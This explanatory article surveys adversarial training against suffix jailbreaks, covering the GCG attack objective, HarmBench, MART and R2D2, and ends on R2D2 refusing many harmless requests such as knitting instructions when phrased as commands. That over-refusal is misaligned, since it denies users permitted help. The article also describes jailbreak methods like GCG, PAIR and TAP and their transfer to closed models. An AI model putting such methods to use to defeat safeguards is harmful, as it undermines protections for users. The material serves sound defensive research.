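# Adversarial training against suffix jailbreaks: R2D2, continuous adversarial training, and the model access they require

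## Suffix attacks and the idea of training against them

A suffix attack is a way to make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of text, often gibberish, that a computer search has picked because it makes the model comply. Adversarial training is a defence against such attacks. While a developer fine-tunes the model (continues its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), a program keeps generating attacks against the current version, and the training teaches the model to refuse despite them. The idea comes from image recognition, and much of the difficulty in applying it to language models has to do with the form in which they take in text.

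### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. The model replaces each input token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it learned during training, and does all its later calculations on these vectors. A prompt is therefore both a sequence of tokens and a sequence of vectors, but a user can choose only the tokens.

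Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as p(y | x). They calculate it by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36. These products become very small for long strings, so researchers use the negative logarithm, −log p, which is zero for a string the model is certain to produce, about 1.02 for a probability of 0.36, and larger for less likely strings.

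A gradient gives, for each number that enters a calculation, the rate at which the result would change if that number moved a little. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker instead needs gradients for the input, which the same calculation can provide while the weights are held fixed.

Refusals come from training too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes safety post-training as teaching models not to fulfil harmful requests, and adds that the model must also resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusal. Resistance to jailbreaks is a further requirement because refusal training makes a compliant answer to a harmful request very unlikely, but the model can still produce it. A suffix attack looks for an input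 that makes that answer likely again.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The standard form of the attack comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Call the harmful request x, the suffix s, and the target opening t, a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. The attacker wants the suffix s that minimises

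−log p(t | x followed by s)

The weights stay as they are, and so does x. Only the suffix varies.

The only part of the harmful answer that the formula includes is its first phrase. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful text, but that would require one specific wording where many would serve, and it would tie the suffix to a single request when they wanted one that worked on many. Targeting a single agreeable word would be too little, because a suffix could then succeed by making the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless. They compromised on the opening phrase because language models have been observed to tend to continue as they began. A model can still open with agreement and then decline, so a low value of the formula doesn't guarantee a successful attack, and someone has to read the answer to know whether the attack worked.

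The search is hard because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about 10^90 forms, far too many to try. The attacker also cannot use ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts values in small steps, because there is no token halfway between two others. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the search method of the 2023 paper, uses the gradient as a rough guide to which token swaps look promising, then tests a limited number of them by running the model. The tests are necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a larger one.

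Even with this help, the search is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. But Zou and colleagues used the search to elicit 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, a model whose weights are public. In a stricter test, in which the model had to output a given harmful string word for word, GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings, while AutoPrompt, the best of the earlier methods they tried, succeeded on 25.

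Calculating these gradients requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish. However, a suffix found using open models can also work on closed ones, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models and many requests at once, then tried them on commercial systems that had played no part in the search. The suffixes succeeded in up to 84% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The paper speculates that the rates differ because Vicuna, one of the open models, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs and so may share weaknesses with OpenAI's models. All of these systems date from 2023, so the figures do not show how often suffixes transfer to the models now in service.

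### The min-max formula

Image classifiers have a similar weakness in a simpler form. Someone who changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see can make a network put the wrong label on it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack and the defence as a single problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

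Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The loss L is high when the network predicts the correct label poorly, and E is the average over the training examples.

In the formula's inner step, the training program holds the weights fixed and searches for the change δ that raises the loss the most, as an attacker would. In the outer step, it updates the weights to lower the loss under that change. The updated network has different weak points, so the program alternates between the two steps until training ends.

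The formulation is attractive because if the loss is small under the worst change in S, it is small under every change in S, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee covers nothing outside S, and it holds only if the inner step finds the worst change, whereas a practical search only finds a bad one. Mądry and colleagues had some reassuring evidence that the search works well enough. They started their gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the runs ended at closely similar losses, with no outliers. A much stronger attack might still exist, but the gradient search did not find one. This evidence concerns smooth changes to pixels, and there is no reason to assume that it carries over to text.

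The method did not solve the problem for images either. Under the strongest attacks in the 2017 tests, the best network still labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR10, a standard test set. In 2023, Zou and colleagues wrote that practitioners in computer vision almost never used the best defences of this kind, because they required too much computation, made the systems worse at their ordinary tasks and protected only against a narrowly defined attack. Proposals to train language models in the same way face the same objections.

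*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets out two changes that the formula needs for language models. The first concerns the attacker's aim. In the image version, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, so the inner step maximises the loss on the right answer. For a chatbot, the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal, and an attack that merely disrupted the refusal might produce harmless nonsense. The inner step therefore makes a particular harmful answer as probable as it can, as in the suffix objective above. The outer step must then make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable under the attack.

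The other change is to the input, since one can add 0.01 to the brightness of a pixel but not to a word. In a suffix attack, the "+" in x + δ means "followed by", and S is the set of all token strings of a given length. The change no longer has to be imperceptible, because the attacker has full control over the added tokens and does not care how odd they look. The inner step is now a slow token search. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, and adversarial training has to keep attacking the model as it changes. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), from February 2024, handles this by keeping a pool of suffixes and improving them throughout training, while CAT and CAPO, from May 2024, replace the token search with shifts to the embeddings.

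### Attack success rate and its error

The usual score for an attack, and for a defence against it, is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that elicit the behaviour in question:

ASR = (1/N) × the sum of c(answer, behaviour) over all N test cases

The function c is the judge, which is usually a program but sometimes a person. It returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Two successes in 40 attempts give an ASR of 5%.

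Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a certain kind of request. An estimate from 40 attempts is imprecise. The textbook error bar extends 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/N on either side of the observed rate p, where N is the number of attempts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this method is unreliable for small tests. When no attempts succeed, the error bar has zero width, as if the test had proved the model invulnerable. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and regard the so-called exact interval as usable but somewhat too wide. The 95% intervals for 40 attempts are as follows.

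| Result | Textbook formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |

So a defence that stops all 40 attacks may still have a true failure rate of about 9%. Forty attempts are also too few to rank two good defences. Suppose attacks succeed twice in 40 attempts against one model and never in 40 against another. If the models were equally robust, both successes would be against the same model about half the time by chance. A tester would need 368 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit of the exact confidence interval below 1%.

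The number 40 in the example comes from Xhonneux and colleagues, who tested their models on the first 40 items of a standard list because running the attacks on the whole list would have taken too much compute. Those items are not a random sample, and none of the intervals in the table accounts for that.

More attempts would shrink this error but would not make the results of two studies comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it well. Studies can easily fail the first condition. If one team allows a single attempt per request and another allows many and counts the best, their ASRs measure different things. The paper's analogy is judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. For the second condition, the weak point is often the judge, which is meant to approximate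 an ideal expert's verdict but may be as crude as a program that looks for stock phrases.

### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine test set-ups in the earlier literature on automated attacks, and built the HarmBench benchmark to replace them with one. They also found that earlier papers had not standardised how much text the model generates before its output is judged. With judges that search for phrases, this choice alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses the model's most probable token at each step, so that the same prompt always gives the same answer.

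The benchmark consists of 510 harmful behaviours, which its makers wrote after studying the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Of these, 400 are textual:

- 200 plain requests
- 100 requests for copyrighted text
- 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage

The remaining 110 involve an image. Of all 510 behaviours, 100 are for developing attacks and defences, and the other 410 form the test set, which nobody is supposed to use for tuning.

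For most behaviours the judge is a language model, Llama 2 13B, which the team fine-tuned for the task and checked against human labels. For copyright, a separate program tests whether the protected text appears. The judge counts an attempt as a success if the model shows the behaviour or clearly tries to, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. This separates a model's willingness from its competence, which is sensible for testing refusals, but it means that ASR on HarmBench does not measure how much harm the answers could do.

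In the first large comparison, with 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones of the same family. HarmBench has since become a common benchmark in this research, but the paper that introduced it also introduced R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also took their harmful training examples and their judge from HarmBench, so the defences and the test come from closely related material.

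### Kinds of access

The ways someone can attack or defend a model depend on how much access they have to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access for outside auditors, but the same distinctions apply to everyone.

Query access, also called black-box access, lets someone send prompts to a model and read its answers. This is enough to test attacks written by hand or suffixes found on another model.

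White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). Casper and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune the model, but it is better to treat that separately, because a suffix search only requires reading the model, while adversarial training changes its weights.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. A person with the files and the hardware to run them has white-box access and can also change the weights of their own copy.

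A closed model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is one where only the developer and the companies that host it have the weights. Outsiders normally have query access and sometimes a little more, such as the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

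## 2023: the first trials and why adversarial training looked too expensive

Zou and colleagues ended their July 2023 paper by asking whether a developer could fine-tune a model to resist their attack. They suggested adversarial training but left open whether it would work, and whether an attacker could beat the trained model just by running the search for longer. An early trial published two months later failed.

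### The experiment by Jain and colleagues

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the standard defences from image recognition on language models. For adversarial training, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on the Alpaca data, the mostly harmless instructions and answers used to train the chatbot of the same name. They added harmful prompts from a red-teaming collection published by Anthropic researchers, in which people had deliberately tried to make chatbots misbehave. About one in five training examples was a harmful prompt with a stock apology as its target answer. The harmless instructions were needed because a model trained only on refusals soon refuses everything.

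They did this starting from both the raw LLaMA model and the finished Alpaca chatbot. They then sent each model harmful requests, with and without a GCG suffix they had found by attacking two other models, Vicuna and Guanaco. To measure usefulness they ran AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The score is how often it picks the new answer.

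| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | ASR, plain request | ASR, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no harmful prompts | 48.5% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA, trained on the mixture | 45.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca, 500 more steps on the mixture | 47.4% | 89% | 95% |

People cite this as a negative result because of the last column, but the column before it matters more. Alpaca had little or no safety training and complied with 95% of harmful requests before any attack, so the suffix could barely raise that rate. The extra training only lowered it to 89%. Since training on the harmful prompts had barely taught the model to refuse, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that does refuse could learn to keep refusing under attack.

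The judge was also crude, counting an attack as a success whenever the answer contained none of about thirty phrases such as "I'm sorry". Even a confused answer without any of them would count, which may have inflated all of the rates.

Jain and colleagues got worse results when they added a step that made the chatbots' harmful replies in the Anthropic collection less probable, alongside the step that made the apology more probable. The model began answering most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they cut the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt, and they did not report an attack success rate. They don't explain the failure, but a likely cause is that −log p, where p is the probability of the harmful text, has no upper limit. Training can therefore keep raising it by pushing p closer to zero, and nothing stops this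 from damaging the rest of the model.

### Fixed prompts and the missing inner step

This was hardly adversarial training by the min-max formula, because it had no inner step. People had written the prompts earlier, against other chatbots. None contained an optimised suffix, and they stayed the same as the model's weights changed, which is why Mazeika and colleagues call the data static.

Jain and colleagues describe their method as an approximation and say the result may not be surprising, since the model was never trained on the kind of attack used in the test. They used hand-written prompts because they thought generating suffixes during training was computationally infeasible.

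### What one attack costs

A single gradient calculation can be enough to produce an attack on an image model, and even thorough adversarial training uses fewer than ten per training step. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG requires five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. They allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations across two models, a budget taken from Zou and colleagues.

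Mazeika and colleagues measured 20 minutes per attack on an A100 with a 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, building a pool of 180 attacks from scratch, the number they later used for R2D2, takes 3,600 minutes, or 60 GPU-hours. Jain and colleagues' entire Alpaca fine-tuning took half a day on four smaller graphics cards, or about 48 GPU-hours. The 60 GPU-hours also cover attacks on only one version of the model, and the next weight updates will start to make those attacks obsolete.

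Their own 500-step run would have used 12,800 harmful prompts if each step used 128 examples, as in their original fine-tuning, and a fifth of those were harmful. Generating a new GCG attack to replace each prompt would have taken about 4,270 GPU-hours, or nearly six months on one A100.

A large company could afford that for a small model, but it was a lot for a university group. The compute needed to run a model also grows roughly in line with its number of weights, so the same exercise with 70 billion weights would take about ten times as long. The attacker's task is much easier because one suffix can work on many requests. An attacker can search once and reuse the result, while the defender has to keep searching throughout training.

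### The case for gray-box defences

Jain and colleagues concluded from these costs that researchers were judging defences for language models by the wrong standard. In computer vision, researchers take a defence seriously only if it withstands an attacker with full, white-box access to it. Jain and colleagues proposed concentrating instead on gray-box attackers, who cannot see key parts of the system, such as the model's weights or the filter in front of it.

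They reason partly that the companies behind systems like ChatGPT keep the weights secret anyway. They also note that working products often rely on secret parameters for security, citing Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID. Where the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix.

They also wanted to limit attackers by how much computation they can use instead of by how far they may change the input. Under that limit, a defence that makes attacks need much more computation is worth having even if a determined attacker could break it. By that standard, simple filters and paraphrasing did better in their tests than adversarial training.

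The point about public weights is hard to dispute, but the one about secrecy is weaker because Zou and colleagues had already transferred suffixes from open models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Jain and colleagues list as an open question whether attacks that get past a defence also transfer.

The argument that adversarial training takes too much compute also depends on how slow the attack searches of 2023 were. "Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" says this could change quickly, and expects that a much better search would put language models in roughly the position of image classifiers, with strong attacks and weak filters. But the inner step of adversarial training is itself an attack, so a faster search would also reduce the compute the defence needs.

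### Training in rounds

Defenders could generate new attacks with less compute by having a language model write them in ordinary prose. This gives up the gradient-guided search, but a model can write a prompt in seconds, and the defender can request new ones after each stage of training.

Deng, Wang and colleagues did this in October 2023 with two sizes of Alpaca, in *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 imitate hand-written jailbreaks, then trained Alpaca to refuse the results. In each round they tested the model on the original prompts, kept those that still worked, and asked GPT-3.5 for more like them. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers for harm from 0 to 10. On prompts of the same kind as the training data, the average harm score for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 8.49 to 0.06 or less. On jailbreaks that other researchers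 had written by hand, it fell from 6.63 to about 2. Scores on five ordinary language benchmarks changed little in most cases, but none of them measures over-refusal.

They also compared fixed prompts with prompts regenerated each round, using the 13-billion-weight model. Regenerating the prompts gave somewhat lower harm scores on all three test sets. Part of this advantage came from reducing overfitting. The model trained on the fixed set was more prone to giving the refusal it had learned and then continuing with unrelated text, which the grader sometimes scored as harmful. The comparison provides no evidence about suffixes.

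Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, ran a larger version at Meta in November. Companies then relied on people to find a model's weaknesses (Meta had used more than 350 for Llama 2 Chat, over several months), and Ge and colleagues wanted to automate the work. They started from about 2,400 hand-written adversarial prompts, 1,700 of them for training, and two copies of a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, an attacker and a target. One round went as follows:

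1. The attacker wrote new prompts similar to those that had succeeded in the previous round.
2. The target answered them, and two reward models (models that have learned to predict human ratings) scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. The attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.
4. The target trained on those of its own answers that scored well on both counts.

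The helpfulness score was meant to discourage over-refusal. A curt refusal scored too low to enter the training data, but one that explained the problem and offered something useful could be included. This selection meant that the target learned mainly from attacks it had already withstood, whereas adversarial training in the strict sense uses attacks that succeed. Ge and colleagues partly compensated for this by putting a safety instruction before the prompts in the first round to get better answers, and by sampling several answers to each prompt in the last round.

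The table gives the violation rate, the share of answers that the safety model judged unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's adversarial prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On Ge and colleagues' own test set, the violation rate fell by 84.7%. The safety model that measured this had also chosen the training data, so its scores were not independent, and the team had people check the result. The human raters found that the rate fell by about half, from 17.2% before training to 8.0% after. The raters found a rate of 4.2% for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Helpfulness on the team's own questions fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth.

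The bottom row of the table is the best evidence from 2023 that attacks need to adapt. Between rounds 1 and 2, the model improved by about a third on both fixed test sets but not at all against the attacker, which had also been learning.

By round 4 the attacker was succeeding only about one time in ten, which left too little material for another round, so the team stopped. They thought further progress would need attacks from other sources, such as GCG or human red-teamers. Later work took up the multi-round idea. *Active Attacks* (2025) introduces a new attacker after each fine-tuning of the target to search for weaknesses the previous attacker missed, and *MTSA* (2025) applies multi-round training to multi-turn conversations.

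Ge and colleagues also tried GCG suffixes as the source of attacks. The suffixes drew the most harmful answers of any method in the first round, but lost much of their effect after the target model had one round of safety training. Training on them also did little for safety on ordinary harmful prompts. The team attributes this to the suffixes being ungrammatical and always at the end of the request, which makes them easy for a model to recognise. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the model became harder to attack with any suffix or only learned to recognise suffixes like those it had seen. In the second case, a new search against the updated weights could still succeed.

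### The position at the end of 2023

Jain and colleagues had called large-scale adversarial training "unappealing" for language models, and no published result on suffix attacks contradicted them. The model that best resisted GCG was Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained through repeated rounds of manual red-teaming. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the 7B version on HarmBench, GCG had an ASR of 32.5%, compared with 65.5% for Vicuna 7B. Zou and colleagues had asked whether more of the usual safety training would help, and these results partly answer that question, since the training helped but still let about a third of the attacks through.

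A better method would have to generate each attack on the current model in far less than 20 minutes, without falling back on prompts that people or language models could have written. The attacks would also have to stay varied. Otherwise, training would run out of useful examples, as it did for Ge and colleagues, or teach the model to spot a particular kind of gibberish. The outer step needed work too, because the obvious way to make harmful answers less probable had left Alpaca repeating one token. A fair test would have to start with a model that refuses plain requests and run a new search against the trained version, and Jain and colleagues had done neither.

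In 2019, Zhu and colleagues had already trained a language model against attacks without any token search, by shifting the embeddings, but they did so to improve the model's ordinary performance. Jain and colleagues mentioned the method in their review of earlier work but did not try it as a defence.

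## February 2024: R2D2 trains on suffixes that keep changing

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, which met several of these requirements. It runs GCG during training, which Jain and colleagues had thought infeasible, and it limits the computation needed by spreading each search over the whole training run.

### The pool of suffixes

R2D2's pool contains 180 test cases. Each consists of a harmful request with a suffix, plus the target opening that the suffix should elicit. The model is the base version of Mistral 7B, which has learned to continue text but not to act as a chatbot. One iteration of training goes as follows:

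1. The program picks 8 of the 180 test cases at random.
2. It runs five steps of GCG on each of them against the model's current weights. This is the inner step.
3. It measures how probable the model makes the target opening and a refusal after each updated prompt, and how well the model predicts the answers in a batch of ordinary conversations.
4. It combines these measurements into one loss and changes the weights to lower it. This is the outer step.

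The updated suffixes stay in the pool until the program picks them again. Every 50 iterations, the program also resets a random 20% of the pool (36 test cases), so the search on those cases starts over. Training ends after 500 iterations.

Keeping the suffixes saves most of the computation. Jain and colleagues ran GCG for about 500 steps per model in their tests, while R2D2 runs only five steps at a time. Five can be enough because a single weight update changes the model very little. A suffix that worked fairly well 20 iterations ago is probably still a good starting point, and a few token swaps can adapt it to the new weights. The idea came from Shafahi and colleagues' 2019 work on speeding up adversarial training for image classifiers.

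The saving is easy to estimate. Eight full attacks in each of 500 iterations would mean 4,000 searches, or about 1,330 GPU-hours at 20 minutes each. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, which is 128 GPU-hours for the searches and the weight updates together. (Xhonneux and colleagues later assumed a longer run with larger batches, so their estimate of the cost is higher.)

The drawback is that the training attacks are weak. The program picks each test case about once every 22 iterations, so a suffix that is never reset gets about 110 GCG steps in the whole run, roughly a fifth of a normal search. The model also keeps changing between those steps.

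Carrying suffixes over from one training step to the next can also limit their variety. Each GCG step swaps one token, so a suffix changes little in five steps. Without resets, the model would spend the entire run on suffixes descended from the same 180 strings, and it might learn to resist those rather than suffixes in general. Resets replace most of these searches, leaving only about 24 of the original 180 by the end. A higher reset rate would add variety but give each search less time to find a suffix that works. Mazeika and colleagues chose 20% without reporting how other rates perform, so it is unclear how much the resets contribute.

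### The three losses

The loss that the outer step lowers is a sum of three terms:

away = −log(1 − p(target))

toward = −log p(refusal)

utility = −log p(answer), averaged over ordinary conversations

Here p(target) is the probability of the target opening after the attacked prompt, and p(refusal) is the probability of a fixed refusal sentence after the same prompt. The conversations come from UltraChat, a public collection of instructions and answers.

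Suppose the model gives the target opening a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.1 when a suffix is attached to the prompt. After some training, it gives them 0.01 and 0.9 on the same prompt and suffix. The two safety terms change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p(target) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Away loss | 0.693 | 0.010 |
| p(refusal) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Toward loss | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| Sum | 2.996 | 0.115 |

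This away loss cannot go below zero, whereas Jain and colleagues' training could raise −log p without limit. Lowering p(target) from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises −log p(target) by 4.6 but lowers the away loss by only 0.01. Once the model has mostly stopped producing the target, the away term therefore has almost no further effect on the weights.

The worked example is simplified. A target opening may have 20 tokens, and if each has a probability of 0.8, the whole phrase has a probability of only about 0.012. The away loss is then also about 0.012, even though the attack works, since the model would output the phrase if it always chose the most probable token. When the away term is applied to whole phrases, as in Mazeika and colleagues' formula, it therefore starts out small, and the toward term has to provide most of the training signal.

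The utility term is meant to keep the model from refusing everything. It raises the loss when the model gets worse at answering the UltraChat instructions, so the loss should be lowest when the model refuses the attacks and answers the rest. Mazeika and colleagues describe the loss as the unweighted sum of the three terms. Xhonneux and colleagues, who say they adopted the same settings, give the two safety terms half the weight of the utility term.

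Adversarial training on images makes a classifier's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Mazeika and colleagues instead describe their training as restricting what the model can output. Success would mean that no prompt leads to the harmful answer, and 180 test cases are probably too few to achieve that.

### Protection against GCG

After training, the team ran new GCG searches against the finished model. The ASR was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The full results in the appendix are slightly different: 5.5%, 32.5% and 30.0%. Suffixes optimised for many requests at once succeeded in 4.9% of cases, and suffixes transferred from Llama 2 and Vicuna never succeeded.

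Zou and colleagues had asked whether an attacker could beat an adversarially trained model by searching for longer. Mazeika and colleagues tracked GCG's search step by step. It soon found suffixes that made the target opening probable for Zephyr 7B, a chatbot also built on Mistral 7B. Its loss never fell as low against R2D2, and the ASR stayed low too.

The averages combine kinds of request with very different results. The next table separates HarmBench's three kinds of text request and gives each model's ASR when the tester sends the request alone, then with a GCG suffix.

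| Requests | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.0% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 34.5% | 1.0% → 0.0% |
| With a passage | 86.0% → 90.0% | 3.0% → 58.0% | 48.0% → 21.0% |
| Copyright | 11.0% → 7.0% | 0.0% → 3.0% | 7.0% → 1.0% |

R2D2 refused almost all harmful requests without an attack suffix and all of them with one. Llama 2 refused every harmful request without a suffix but complied with a third of them when the suffix was added, so ordinary refusal training alone cannot explain R2D2's result.

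The results for R2D2, in the middle row, are odder. It complied with 48 of 100 requests that came with a passage, but only 21 when an optimised suffix was added and none with the transferred suffixes. The most likely explanation is that R2D2 learned both to refuse some harmful requests and to treat gibberish as a reason to refuse. Ge and colleagues had suspected that their own model recognised suffixes in this way.

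Recognising suffixes is still a useful defence if an attacker cannot find one that the model fails to recognise. GCG had full access to R2D2's weights and gradients and mostly failed to find any. But a gradient search can fail either because no working prompt exists or because the gradients no longer lead to one. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported a 100% success rate against R2D2 with an attack adapted to the model. The low GCG rates therefore measure how well R2D2 resists one search method and provide little evidence about the worst prompt an attacker could find.

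### Attacks that look different

HarmBench also includes attacks that produce readable text, and R2D2 was much weaker against several of them. In PAIR, a second language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's answer and revises its attempt. TAP does the same but branches into several revisions at each stage. In Stochastic Few-Shot, an attacker model writes new prompts after seeing examples of earlier ones that made the target opening more probable. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks written by people and recombines them over many generations. The table gives the ASR over all 400 text behaviours.

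| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt (an older suffix search) | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 improved on Zephyr under every attack, including some that have little in common with GCG. The success rate of hand-written jailbreaks, which contain no optimised tokens, fell from 66.0% to 13.6%. But PAIR's success rate fell by only 11 percentage points, and TAP's by 6. These attacks rewrite the request itself, so the prompt contains neither the original wording nor a strange string after it.

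Llama 2 7B Chat shows nearly the opposite pattern. After Meta's manual red-teaming, it was weakest against suffix searches and strong against almost everything else. Both models did best against the kinds of attack they had trained on. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from R2D2 that training may have to include several different attacks to give general protection.

They also rank R2D2 third among the open-weight models by average ASR, behind Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat, but the results in their appendix suggest it is fourth. Across the 16 text tests there, one of which is the unmodified request, R2D2 averages about 19%, while the three Llama 2 Chat models (7B, 13B and 70B) average between 8% and 11%. A developer worried about jailbreaks in general would have had little reason to prefer R2D2 to Llama 2 Chat.

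Xhonneux and colleagues later retested R2D2 on 40 HarmBench requests and measured an ASR of zero for both GCG and AutoDAN. For PAIR they report 40% in their text and 60% in their results table. The 60% fits better with the earlier measurement, in which PAIR succeeded on 57.5% of the plain requests. But even if the 60% is correct, with only 40 requests its Wilson interval is 45% to 74%. They also found that an attack that puts many examples of compliance before the request succeeded 42.5% of the time.

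### The missing control

Zephyr is the natural baseline because both models started as Mistral 7B and trained on UltraChat with the same code. However, Zephyr also went through a second stage that R2D2 skipped. This stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Zephyr's developers used DPO to make the model more helpful, without trying to teach it to avoid harmful answers, so this stage may have made Zephyr easier to attack.

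Smaller models provide some evidence for this. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 open-weight models with up to 5 billion weights, including some both with and without a DPO stage. In most cases the version without DPO was more robust. With DPO, MiniCPM-2B complied with 45.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6% without it. Under GCG, the rates were 50.0% with DPO and 12.9% without.

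If DPO had a similar effect on Zephyr, part of the gap between 69.5% and 5.5% comes from R2D2 skipping that stage. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since R2D2's rate under GCG is also far below Llama 2's, and R2D2 explicitly trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A proper control would be Mistral 7B after the same UltraChat training, without DPO or R2D2. A second control, trained to refuse the same harmful requests without suffixes, would show how much the inner step adds.

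The comparison of usefulness has the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to conversational questions out of 10. R2D2 scored 6.0 and Zephyr 7.34, but the team cautions that these scores are not exactly comparable because only Zephyr had DPO. They compare R2D2 with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, Mistral's own chatbot of that size, which scored 6.5, and conclude that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance. But Mistral Instruct was also trained differently, so the half-point difference doesn't isolate R2D2's effect on usefulness any better than the larger gap to Zephyr does.

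### Harmless requests that R2D2 refused

In May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues found a more serious problem, which was that R2D2 refused many harmless requests. They wrote 40 such requests as commands, in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones in HarmBench. These included requests for stories, explanations of photosynthesis and football, and instructions for knitting a scarf. R2D2 answered 17 of the 40 (42.5%) and refused the rest, while Zephyr answered them all.

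R2D2's refusals depended heavily on phrasing. It refused when the user commanded it to tell a story, but agreed when the user asked politely whether it could. R2D2 had learned to refuse on HarmBench behaviours, which are phrased as commands, so a command was a simple clue that refusing would lower the loss. The UltraChat examples should have taught the model that many commands are harmless, but evidently they did not teach it well enough.

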